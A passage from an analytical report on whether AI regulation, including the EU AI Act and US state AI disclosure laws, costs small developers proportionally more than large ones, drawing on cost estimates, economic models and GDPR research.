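By these figures, a company with ten employees pays more than six times as much per employee as one with a hundred. The exact ratio depends on the assumed half-and-half split. The largest fixed item, €62,400 a year for one full-time person to oversee the system, is easier to defend.

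### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation used these estimates in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to calculate a total cost for the European economy. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry US think tank. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the report's author, Mueller, wrote that the Act would also reduce AI investment by almost 20% and cost a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000.

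Three of the study's authors, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied that September in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They objected that the Center had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which they took to be 10% of the total. They also said it had ignored what companies already did. The study's yearly projections support them. Adding up its highest estimates for 2021 to 2025 gives almost exactly the Center's total, and changing the assumptions lowers that total sharply.

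| Assumptions | EU total, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no existing compliance | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, existing practice counted | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, existing practice counted | €2.4 billion |
| The same 10%, with the cost of certification added | €4.4 billion |

Most of the gap therefore comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Mueller also said that the debate depended on this share, in a WIRED article excerpted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Commission expected it to be 5% to 15%. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German AI start-ups, suggests that this range may be too low. Of the 559 start-ups the institute could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. If a quarter of all AI investment were high-risk, the €2.4 billion would become about €6 billion.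 That figure is probably too high, because the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest product, and many had several products.

The Center's €400,000 figure was better supported. CEPS complained that the Center had probably just added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to the yearly €71,400, but the original study does the same addition and gives €401,450 as the upper first-year cost for a company with 100 employees. The figure is a fair worst case for a company with no quality management system. In the WIRED article that ITIF excerpts, Commission staff said that the EU's impact assessment left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and that including it would be "misleading". Medical-device makers may already have one, but a new software company is less likely to.

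In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson examined the costs to individual organisations and criticised the Commission's analysis. They also discussed the report from the Center, which they called a "high-profile US lobbyist".

Later sources quote the 17% figure without most of its conditions. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, write that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, without mentioning that the estimate applies to high-risk systems. They cite a 2021 piece by Laurer and colleagues, apparently the reply that tried to correct the misunderstanding. A January 2026 commentary in Fortune attributes the 17% to "industry estimates" and uses it in an argument about American state laws.

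No company has yet had to pay these costs, because the high-risk rules are not in force. The EU has deferred them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe.

### The German estimate

Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The initial cost is well above the CEPS range, even for a company with no quality management system. The article does not break down the estimate, so it is unclear whether the office included more tasks or assumed higher wages. The two estimates may share some weaknesses, since CEPS took its tables of tasks and times from a method that the German government developed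 with the same office.

The German estimate is easy to misread because the article is about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while the estimate covers high-risk systems. A company can have a high-risk system without having trained a large model, and a frontier developer may offer no high-risk products, so the estimate doesn't show what it costs to follow the code.

Another German document puts the cost to business at zero. In its draft of the national law implementing the AI Act, the digital ministry (BMDS, 2025) counted no compliance costs for companies because their duties come directly from the EU regulation. Both figures can be right, since the ministry counted only the costs that the German law would add.

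### PerceptIn and the $16,000 figure

A striking American example is PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving start-up that closed in late 2025. James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who advise clients on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, described its costs in a January 2026 Fortune commentary calling for a federal law to override differing state rules. They wrote that PerceptIn had budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice what it spent on research and development.

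These numbers come from a 2023 paper by Wu and Liu, so the spending predates California's SB 53 and all the state AI laws passed in 2025, which number 145 or more by the commentary's count. Richardson and Tanenblatt don't say what the money bought. Driverless-vehicle companies usually need permits and safety checks for each place where their vehicles operate, which would explain why the cost is per deployment. Frontier developers have no comparable expense under the disclosure laws, because they publish one transparency report for each new model, however many customers use it.

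PerceptIn's case shows that a start-up can underestimate the cost of regulation by a factor of more than 34. It is weaker evidence that regulation caused the company to close, because the commentary mentions the compliance costs alongside the closure but does not discuss PerceptIn's sales, funding or competitors.

Richardson and Tanenblatt also cite an analysis by Harvard Kennedy School researchers, in which a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs lowers a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If revenue and other costs stay the same, that 20-point drop means these compliance costs were 10% of revenue before they tripled. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 10% would be $50 million a year, while the illustrative tests and audit in the previous section cost less than $1.5 million in total.

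The figure of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses in California is about personal data. The commentary in Fortune attributes it to the state's "privacy and cybersecurity requirements". That description fits the rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025, although the commentary doesn't name them. A shop with a large customer database might have to comply with such rules even if it had never trained a model, whereas SB 53 would impose no requirements on it.

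### How far the figures carry over

The quality management estimate is the most useful of these figures for judging disclosure laws, because a safety framework also requires written procedures, regular reviews and, in Illinois, an audit. A developer that had to build such a system from nothing and paid the full €401,450 would spend about 0.1% of its yearly revenue if it took in $500 million, but 20% if it took in €2 million. Product rules with fixed costs of this size can be a heavy burden on a small firm. The state disclosure laws would create a similar burden only if legislators extended the full set of duties to companies far below the present revenue threshold.

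None of the figures compares what a small firm and a large one actually spent under the same rule. The CEPS study comes closest, but the difference it reports between small and large firms follows from an assumption about which costs are fixed. The PerceptIn figure is actual spending, but it covers only one company, with no larger competitor for comparison.

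## Why the same duty weighs more on a smaller firm

Whether a disclosure law is harder on smaller developers depends mainly on how much of its cost is fixed. Suppose a firm's yearly compliance cost is

C = F + v × s

Here s is the firm's size, which can be its yearly revenue. F is the fixed cost, which the firm pays whatever its size, and v is the extra compliance cost that comes with each additional dollar of revenue. Dividing both sides by s gives the cost share:

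C / s = F / s + v

As a firm grows, F / s shrinks towards zero, so the cost share falls towards v. The table applies the formula to an invented law with an F of $1 million and a v of 0.02%.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.001 million | 20% |
| $50 million | $1.01 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $1.1 million | 0.22% |
| $5 billion | $2 million | 0.04% |
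| $50 billion | $11 million | 0.022% |

The largest firm pays eleven times as much as the smallest and barely notices, while the smallest loses a fifth of its revenue.

The costs of a safety framework and an audit are mostly fixed (F). The costs of tests and transparency reports are partly variable (v) if firms with more revenue release more models. F also depends on how much of this work a firm already does.

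The state laws also make F depend on size. F is zero for an exempt developer and close to zero for a smaller frontier developer, then jumps to the full amount once revenue passes $500 million. The cost share is therefore highest just above the threshold. The illustrative tests and audit priced earlier cost about $1.4 million, which is 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.003% for one with $50 billion.

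### An estimate for models of different sizes

For a start-up that has hardly sold anything yet, it makes more sense to compare the compliance cost with the investment in its model than with its revenue. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, makes this comparison. It estimates what developers would have to spend under Article 28b, the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society chose this draft because it was the strictest one under negotiation.

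| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total cost | Investment in the model | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

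From the smallest model to the largest, investment grows 33-fold but the compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold. (Dividing the smallest model's compliance cost by its investment gives 1.36%. The published 1.34% seems to count the compliance cost as part of the investment.) Fitting the formula to the top and bottom rows gives a fixed cost F of about €805,000 and a variable cost v of 0.03% of investment, so almost all of the smallest model's compliance cost is fixed.

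That result follows from a few assumptions about staff time. For a model at 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed that five extra people on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal evaluation, and that each tenfold increase in compute would add a third to the time. Outside experts would cost $3,000 a day. It assumed that the chance of failing the first external evaluation and needing a second would be 10% for a model at 10^24 and 90% for one at 10^26. Paperwork would cost the same at every size, and €330,000 of that €360,000 is the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system from the European Commission's 2021 study. A company needs to set up such a system only once, so charging it to every model overstates the cost for a developer that releases several.

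Evaluation may well cost more than this. If both kinds of testing cost ten times as much and the paperwork cost stayed the same, compliance would cost €5.0 million at 10^24 and €10.9 million at 10^26, raising the cost shares to 8.2% and 0.55%. The smaller model's share would still be 15 times the larger one's, compared with 19 times in the original estimate. The gap would disappear only if testing costs grew about as fast as investment. To keep the share level, compliance for the model at 10^26 would have to cost €27 million.

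The investment figures are less reliable than the compliance figures. The Future Society assigned half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, €41 million, to every model. Salaries therefore make up two-thirds of the investment at 10^24. A start-up with a payroll of €5 million would invest only €24 million in the same model, and its compliance cost share would be 3.4%, or 21% with the more expensive testing. The estimate also includes the full purchase price of the chips, on the grounds that leading developers buy their own. A developer that rents them spends far less on each model. If a run at 10^26 operations costs about $80 million, in line with the estimate quoted earlier for the California threshold, the same compliance work costs roughly 2% of that rather than 0.07%.

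These choices matter because the organisation was arguing for stricter rules. It called the costs "negligible" and recommended tougher binding requirements for models from 10^24 operations upwards. Its deliberately generous assumptions about staff and salaries raise the cost share, but its large investment figures lower it. The estimate is also three years old. In December 2023 the organisation counted no models at 10^26 operations and only two private companies above 10^25, and the final Act has different duties from the draft. The table is therefore most useful for its overall pattern. It also compares models rather than companies, so a start-up and Google would have the same cost share if they spent the same amount on the same model, even though Google could pay the bill far more easily.

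### What other regulation costs firms of different sizes

The most detailed data available suggest that the smallest American firms don't spend the largest share of their resources on regulation, although they would if fixed costs were the only influence. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured how much of each firm's wage bill pays for compliance work. They used keywords, language-processing software and manual checks to identify which of the 19,636 work tasks described in an occupational database were related to regulation. They used these tasks to score each occupation, then applied the scores to federal data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

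By the most conservative measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. (The Future Society's identical figure is a coincidence.) The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms near the peak spent a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms' and 18% higher than the largest firms'. Across more than 14 million job postings, mid-sized employers also asked for more compliance skills than small or large ones did for the same occupation.

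Trebbi and colleagues find two reasons for the hump. Many rules exempt small firms, so a growing firm becomes subject to more of them. Past a certain size, the advantage of spreading fixed costs outweighs this effect, because a large firm can afford specialists who handle compliance for the whole company. Specialists' share of compliance work is almost three times as large at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. Inspectors might also leave small firms alone, but there was no sign in the data that this played a sizable role.

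The hump is compatible with the formula. The formula describes a single rule that applies to everyone, but a firm's total burden comes from many rules, and the number that apply changes as the firm grows. The state disclosure laws should produce the same shape on a small scale, with the highest cost share falling on developers that have just become large enough to owe the full set of duties.

For AI start-ups, the study's main weakness is that it does not separately measure one-off set-up costs, such as learning the rules and building compliance systems, which may be hardest for a new company. It also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. In surveys, these payments made up 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but the share is probably higher at a young company without a legal department.

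A better-known series of estimates supports the view that small firms pay more. *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy* (Crain and Crain, 2023), a study for the National Association of Manufacturers, put the total cost of federal regulation at $3.079 trillion in 2022, or 12% of the country's output. It estimated the cost per employee at $14,700 for firms with fewer than 50 workers, 20% more than for firms with 100 or more.

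| Type of regulation | Fewer than 50 employees | 50–99 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | $5,600 | $8,300 | $8,500 |
| Environmental | $6,000 | $2,300 | $1,800 |
| Tax compliance | $1,900 | $2,200 | $1,000 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $1,200 | $1,000 | $800 |
| All federal regulation | $14,700 | $13,800 | $12,200 |

Environmental rules account for more than the whole gap. Crain and Crain divided those costs among firms using a statistical estimate that a firm 1% larger spends 0.43% less per employee on pollution control, so a firm ten times larger spends about 63% less. That is good evidence of economies of scale in pollution control, but it doesn't carry over to software companies, which have no smokestack emissions to control. In services, the sector closest to AI development, small firms have a lower estimated total cost per employee than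 large ones, $8,600 against $11,800.

Most criticism of the series concerns the "economic" row, which covers rules on matters such as prices, credit and market entry. The Crains' 2010 study estimated this cost from the gap between the American score on an index of regulatory quality and the top of the index's scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* quotes one of the index's creators, Aart Kraay of the World Bank, as saying that the index did not measure how strict regulation was and that its scale had no fixed top. Using Ireland, the highest-scoring country, as the benchmark lowered the cost from $1.236 trillion to about $448 billion. The Crains replied that they had used the index correctly. The 2023 study uses a different index and compares the United States with five high-ranking countries, which addresses part of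 Kraay's objection. It still infers the cost of thousands of rules from a statistical relationship between countries' index scores and their income, an approach that the Economic Policy Institute's *NAM's "Cost of Regulations" Estimate* called "completely unconvincing" when the Crains used it in 2014.

This criticism weakens the total more than the claim about small firms. Without the economic row, the cost per employee would be about $9,100 at small firms and $3,600 at large ones, a much wider gap. Tax compliance is the row most like a disclosure duty, because it consists of record-keeping and filing. Small firms pay almost twice as much per employee for tax compliance as large ones, and firms with 50 to 99 employees pay the most.

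### How a large firm can gain from a costly rule

A rule that costs a large firm money can still leave it better off if it harms competitors enough. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs is easier to sustain because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first. It can also gain while its rivals stay in business, by raising its price or market share as soon as they cut output. One example in the paper is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Another is an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for dominant firms that relied more on machinery.

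The strategy pays only if the market price rises by more than the large firm's own average cost. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out how far a regulation would raise the price. In a competitive market where all sellers are equally responsive to price, the increase is

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e_D / e_S)

ΔMC is the average increase in sellers' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), weighted by market share. The elasticities e_D and e_S measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to a change in price.

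Suppose small developers have 20% of the market, and a rule adds $1 to their cost of processing a million tokens but nothing to the large developers' marginal cost. Weighted by market share, the average increase is 20 cents. If buyers and sellers are equally responsive to price, the price rises by half of that, or 10 cents. The large developers gain as long as the rule adds less than 10 cents per million tokens to their average cost.

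Disclosure duties raise fixed costs. A safety framework or an audit does not change the cost of answering one more query, so ΔMC is zero, the price stays the same, and the large developer simply pays its own compliance costs. It can gain only if the fixed cost is high enough to make rivals close or to stop new ones from entering. Salop and colleagues allow for this by using a potential entrant's average cost as the relevant cost. According to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, early work on the theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs.

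Salop and colleagues also proposed a test for whether the pursuit of monopoly profits could explain a regulation. If the regulation could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring its supporters such profits, then that motive cannot explain it. The test cannot establish whether the regulation serves the public, because the same rule can protect consumers and enrich a group of producers.

### The regulatory capture charge

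Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer regulation to serve their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock has money in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

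Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarises the charge as being that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said that many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models.

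The three state laws fit Amodei's description better than Sacks's, since exempt developers have no direct obligations and smaller frontier developers have very limited ones. Even the Illinois audit, the largest new fixed cost in any of the three laws, applies only above the revenue threshold. At the illustrative price of $480,000, the audit would cost a developer just above that threshold about 0.1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to deter anyone who can afford to train a frontier model.

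The charge would be more convincing if legislators extended the full duties to small firms, where F / s is large, or if they set up a licensing system. In August, Sacks mainly objected to the idea of an agency that tests and approves models before release, comparing it to the state offices that license drivers and saying it would create long queues. Google would lose some sales during a three-month wait, but a start-up with four months of cash left could fail. None of the three state laws requires a developer to wait for approval. Kahn defends regulation more broadly by pointing to restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant takes far less capital than training a frontier model, so the restaurant trade can lose many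 entrants and remain competitive.

### Who supported the laws

The record is mixed on whether the large laboratories wanted SB 53, and it mostly contradicts the idea that they wanted it to cover their smaller rivals. They should have wanted both if the law protected them from competition. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI fought it and asked California to toughen it only after it had become law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the other positions in September 2025. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose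 it unless legislators amended it.

Legislators had already narrowed the bill to meet the opposition's concerns by the time the committee recorded these positions. They had raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, given frontier developers under the revenue threshold a lighter transparency report, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A laboratory that wanted to burden its up-and-coming rivals would have resisted the higher revenue threshold, since companies with $100 million to $500 million in revenue were the most likely to be burdened by the cost. The committee still listed Anthropic as a supporter of the narrower bill, though it warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

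New York's switch to California's revenue test had a similar effect, because it spares a start-up that trains a very large model before it earns much revenue. a16z's criticism of state bills fits the capture theory, because a capture strategy would hurt the start-ups it invests in. But the firm would also have reason to object if it expected regulation to reduce the value of its investments.

In Illinois, too, the large developers themselves will pay for SB 315's audits. If any of them hoped to gain a competitive advantage from these laws, it would more likely be over another large laboratory than over a small firm. A developer that already publishes detailed system cards loses little when they become compulsory, while a competitor that publishes irregularly has to catch up. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and not on "prescriptive technical mandates", and said it would prefer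 federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Both preferences would suit a company that already publishes routinely, but also one sincerely worried about safety. In any case, the cost is small relative to these companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The illustrative $1.4 million for tests and an audit would be 0.002% of that, and a rival with a tenth of the revenue would pay 0.02%.

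## Evidence from privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to technology firms of every size since May 2018, so its measured effects can help test the fixed-cost argument. It covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU, including foreign companies that sell to them. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It must keep records of how it uses the data, assess the risks, keep the data secure, and answer people who ask to see, correct or delete what it holds on them. Many firms must also appoint a data protection officer. After a data breach, a firm has 72 hours to notify the regulator, the same deadline that New York and Illinois set for AI incident reports. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

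Economists have studied the GDPR closely because it changed the rules for more than 20 million firms on a single date, and much of what those firms do is publicly recorded in app stores, website code and funding databases. Most studies compare the change in a group the law affects with the change in a group it does not. If European start-ups closed 10% fewer deals while American ones closed 5% more, this method would attribute a fall of about 14% to the law.

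Researchers studying the GDPR's effects have difficulty finding a comparison group that the law did not affect. In a survey of the literature, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) notes that the GDPR also covers foreign firms with European customers, and that some companies changed their practices worldwide because it was cheaper than running two systems. An American firm that did so is a poor comparison for a European one. Johnson also warns that any separate shock to the European economy after May 2018 would distort many of the results.

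### Costs and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026) provides the most direct evidence on firm size. It uses records on 37,304 firms from one of the largest cloud-computing providers to compare firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the firms using European data centres stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than those using American ones.

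To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues asked how much more expensive data would have to become to explain the change in the mix of data and computing. Their model can be written as

Q_D / Q_C = A × [(1 + λ) × P_D / P_C]^(−σ)

Q_D and Q_C are the amounts of data and computing a firm uses, P_D and P_C are their prices, and A reflects the firm's own technology. The elasticity σ measures how readily firms switch between data and computing when prices change. The researchers estimated σ from price differences between data centres before the GDPR and got values between 0.32 and 0.44, so firms do not switch readily. λ is the extra cost of data that the cloud bill does not include, and it works like a tax on data. With σ at 0.4, a λ of 22% would lower the ratio of data to computing by about 8%.

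The average hidden tax was 22.4%, and it fell steadily with firm size.

| Firm size, by number of employees | Increase in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Third fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

The GDPR therefore raised the cost of data about twice as much for the smallest firms as for the largest. This is good evidence that compliance was harder for small firms, but fixed costs cannot explain the difference. A firm pays its data protection officer the same salary however much data it stores, so the salary is no reason to store less. The table shows differences in variable cost, v, which is the same for every firm in the cost-share formula. As an explanation, Demirer and colleagues suggest that larger firms have better resources for complying. Fixed costs add to these differences, so the full gap between small and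 large firms is probably wider.

The effect on total costs was small because data is a small share of firms' spending. Demirer and colleagues estimate that production costs rose by 0.62% at software companies, 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing. A software company whose data costs rose by twice the average would have paid roughly 1.2% more in total, if data made up the usual share of its spending. These estimates exclude multinationals and depend on the assumption that European and American firms would have followed the same trend in computing efficiency without the law. They are also noisy enough for individual firms that about 15% of the estimated hidden taxes are negative.

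Most evidence on the fixed costs comes from surveys. Demirer and colleagues quote reported compliance costs ranging from $1.7 million for small and mid-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest firms. If both figures are right, the largest firms paid about 41 times as much, but many of them have far more than 41 times the revenue. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different surveys of different kinds of firms.

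Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared the profits and sales of firms with more and less exposure to EU markets before and after 2018. They found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales did not fall, which suggests that the GDPR hurt these firms by raising their costs rather than by driving away customers.

Frey and Presidente's earlier results were larger. *The GDPR effect* reported that companies targeting EU markets lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. The two sets of figures describe different groups of firms, because the earlier analysis covered all sectors in 61 countries, according to VoxEU. It also measured exposure by the share of an industry's output that went to the EU, so a firm with no European customers could count as exposed if its domestic competitors exported heavily to the EU.

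Johnson concludes from the literature as a whole that small firms lost more than large ones, a difference that an average fall in profits does not show.

### Investment in start-ups

After the GDPR took effect, the number of funding deals per week for European start-ups fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) reported these results in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, using data from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. Their data ended in September 2018, only four months after the law took effect.

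The version they published in 2021 covers January 2014 to April 2019 and adds a second database. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises the results:

| European ventures | Change in monthly deals, relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All | −26.1% |
| Up to three years old | −30.3% |
| More dependent on data | −31% |
| Early-stage deals | −34% |

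The youngest ventures did slightly worse than average. The size of the overall fall is more striking, but it is open to question because it comes from comparing Europe with the United States, and an American boom would produce the same result as a European slump. If investors moved money from Europe to the United States, the comparison would also count it twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes an American boom a less likely explanation. The effect was larger in the first six months than afterwards, and the data end too early to show whether investment recovered.

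Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter test. They compared Europe with the United States, and also compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not. A general slump in European investment would affect both kinds of industry, so the second comparison removes its effect. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%. American investors also led fewer rounds and invested alone less often. The lead investors in completed rounds were closer to the start-ups they funded, perhaps because it is harder to judge from abroad whether a young company's use of data is legal.

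### Apps that disappeared or never appeared

The largest effect in the literature was on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for about 3.3% of usage, so most people would not have missed them. Janßen and colleagues argue that the new apps that were never released were a bigger loss, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate, using a model of how readily people substitute one app for another, that the benefit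 to users would fall by about a third in the long run.

Kollnig and Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of these apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps since the store opened ten years earlier. On one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store shrank only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters of 2018.

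Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies, but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, were more likely to leave, with 29.7% gone within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. The comparison between countries gives their case less support. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, while the figures for six countries outside Europe's markets and languages, including Japan and India, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either a law with worldwide effects or a worldwide removal of apps by Google could produce that pattern.

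Google's clear-out explains the fall in new apps less well than it explains the exits. Kollnig and Binns suggest that stricter review and changes to the store's search results discouraged developers, but the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018. Something other than Google's policies must have contributed, possibly the GDPR. A maturing app market could have produced a similar fall, however, and there is no unaffected group of apps for comparison. The 47.2% figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the law's effect on new apps, and Google's clear-out probably accounts for much of the one-third figure for exits.

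### Websites and their suppliers

The GDPR also changed which suppliers businesses used. Most websites use outside suppliers to show advertisements, count visitors or play videos, and many of those suppliers collect personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the suppliers of more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%.

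Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising. Websites still used 6% fewer advertising suppliers than before the GDPR, and that market was 6.3% more concentrated. Weak enforcement may explain the recovery, because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites had also been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so even after returning to the old level, they could still have had fewer than they would have had without the GDPR.

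A second study found a much smaller change. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after. Concentration rose by 1.7% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. Google gained ground in some markets and lost it in others.

| Market | Google's share before the GDPR | Change, in percentage points |
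|---|---|---|
| All services | 29.7% | +0.3 |
| Visitor analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Content delivery and programming tools | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |

Google lost customers too, but it gained share overall because its rivals lost relatively more. The two studies' results differ partly because Peukert and colleagues measured the average over six months, whereas the 17% describes a single week. Their main data also came from computers in California, so they could have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors.

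Less popular websites cut their suppliers more than popular ones did. Websites also made cuts when the law did not apply because neither they nor their visitors were in the EU. Peukert and colleagues see this as a sign of the EU's influence abroad. Piracy websites, which have little reason to worry about privacy regulators, showed no significant change, which makes a worldwide change unrelated to the GDPR a less likely explanation.

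### Neutral and positive effects

Johnson's survey covers several studies that found little or no harm. The GDPR had no apparent effect on the connections between internet networks or on how much content websites published. The evidence on innovation is mixed, although several studies suggest that the law held back products that rely on data.

Some firms gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites' use of privacy-related suppliers, such as those that manage consent requests, more than doubled during 2018. Other research cited by Demirer and colleagues found that the data advertisers could still collect became more valuable on average. National Board of Trade Sweden's *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025) says that data rules can help trade by increasing trust, but it finds that the GDPR has created uncertainty and high compliance costs, and it proposes revising the regulation.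 The cost estimates above do not subtract the value of better privacy, which is much harder to measure.

### What carries over to safety disclosure

The GDPR and the state AI laws both require firms to document what they do and report when something goes wrong, but they are very different in most other respects.

| | GDPR | State AI disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | More than 20 million | Probably five to ten large developers, and any smaller frontier developers |
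| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million for the main duties |
| Main requirements | Conditions on the use of personal data, with records and notices | Published frameworks and reports, with notices of incidents |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million to $3 million per violation |
| Customer's liability for a supplier's violation | Shared in some cases | None |

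The GDPR affected firms through paperwork, limits on using data, legal uncertainty, and customers' preference for large suppliers. How far the GDPR evidence applies to AI safety disclosure laws depends on which of these caused each effect.

Of the burdens created by privacy law, paperwork is the most relevant to AI safety disclosure laws, because a safety framework requires the same kind of work as a GDPR compliance programme, including written procedures, legal review and a process for reporting incidents. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, 85% listed administrative burdens as a challenge and 48% mentioned additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may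 understate the problem. However, many app developers are tiny, whereas the state AI laws spare small firms this work.

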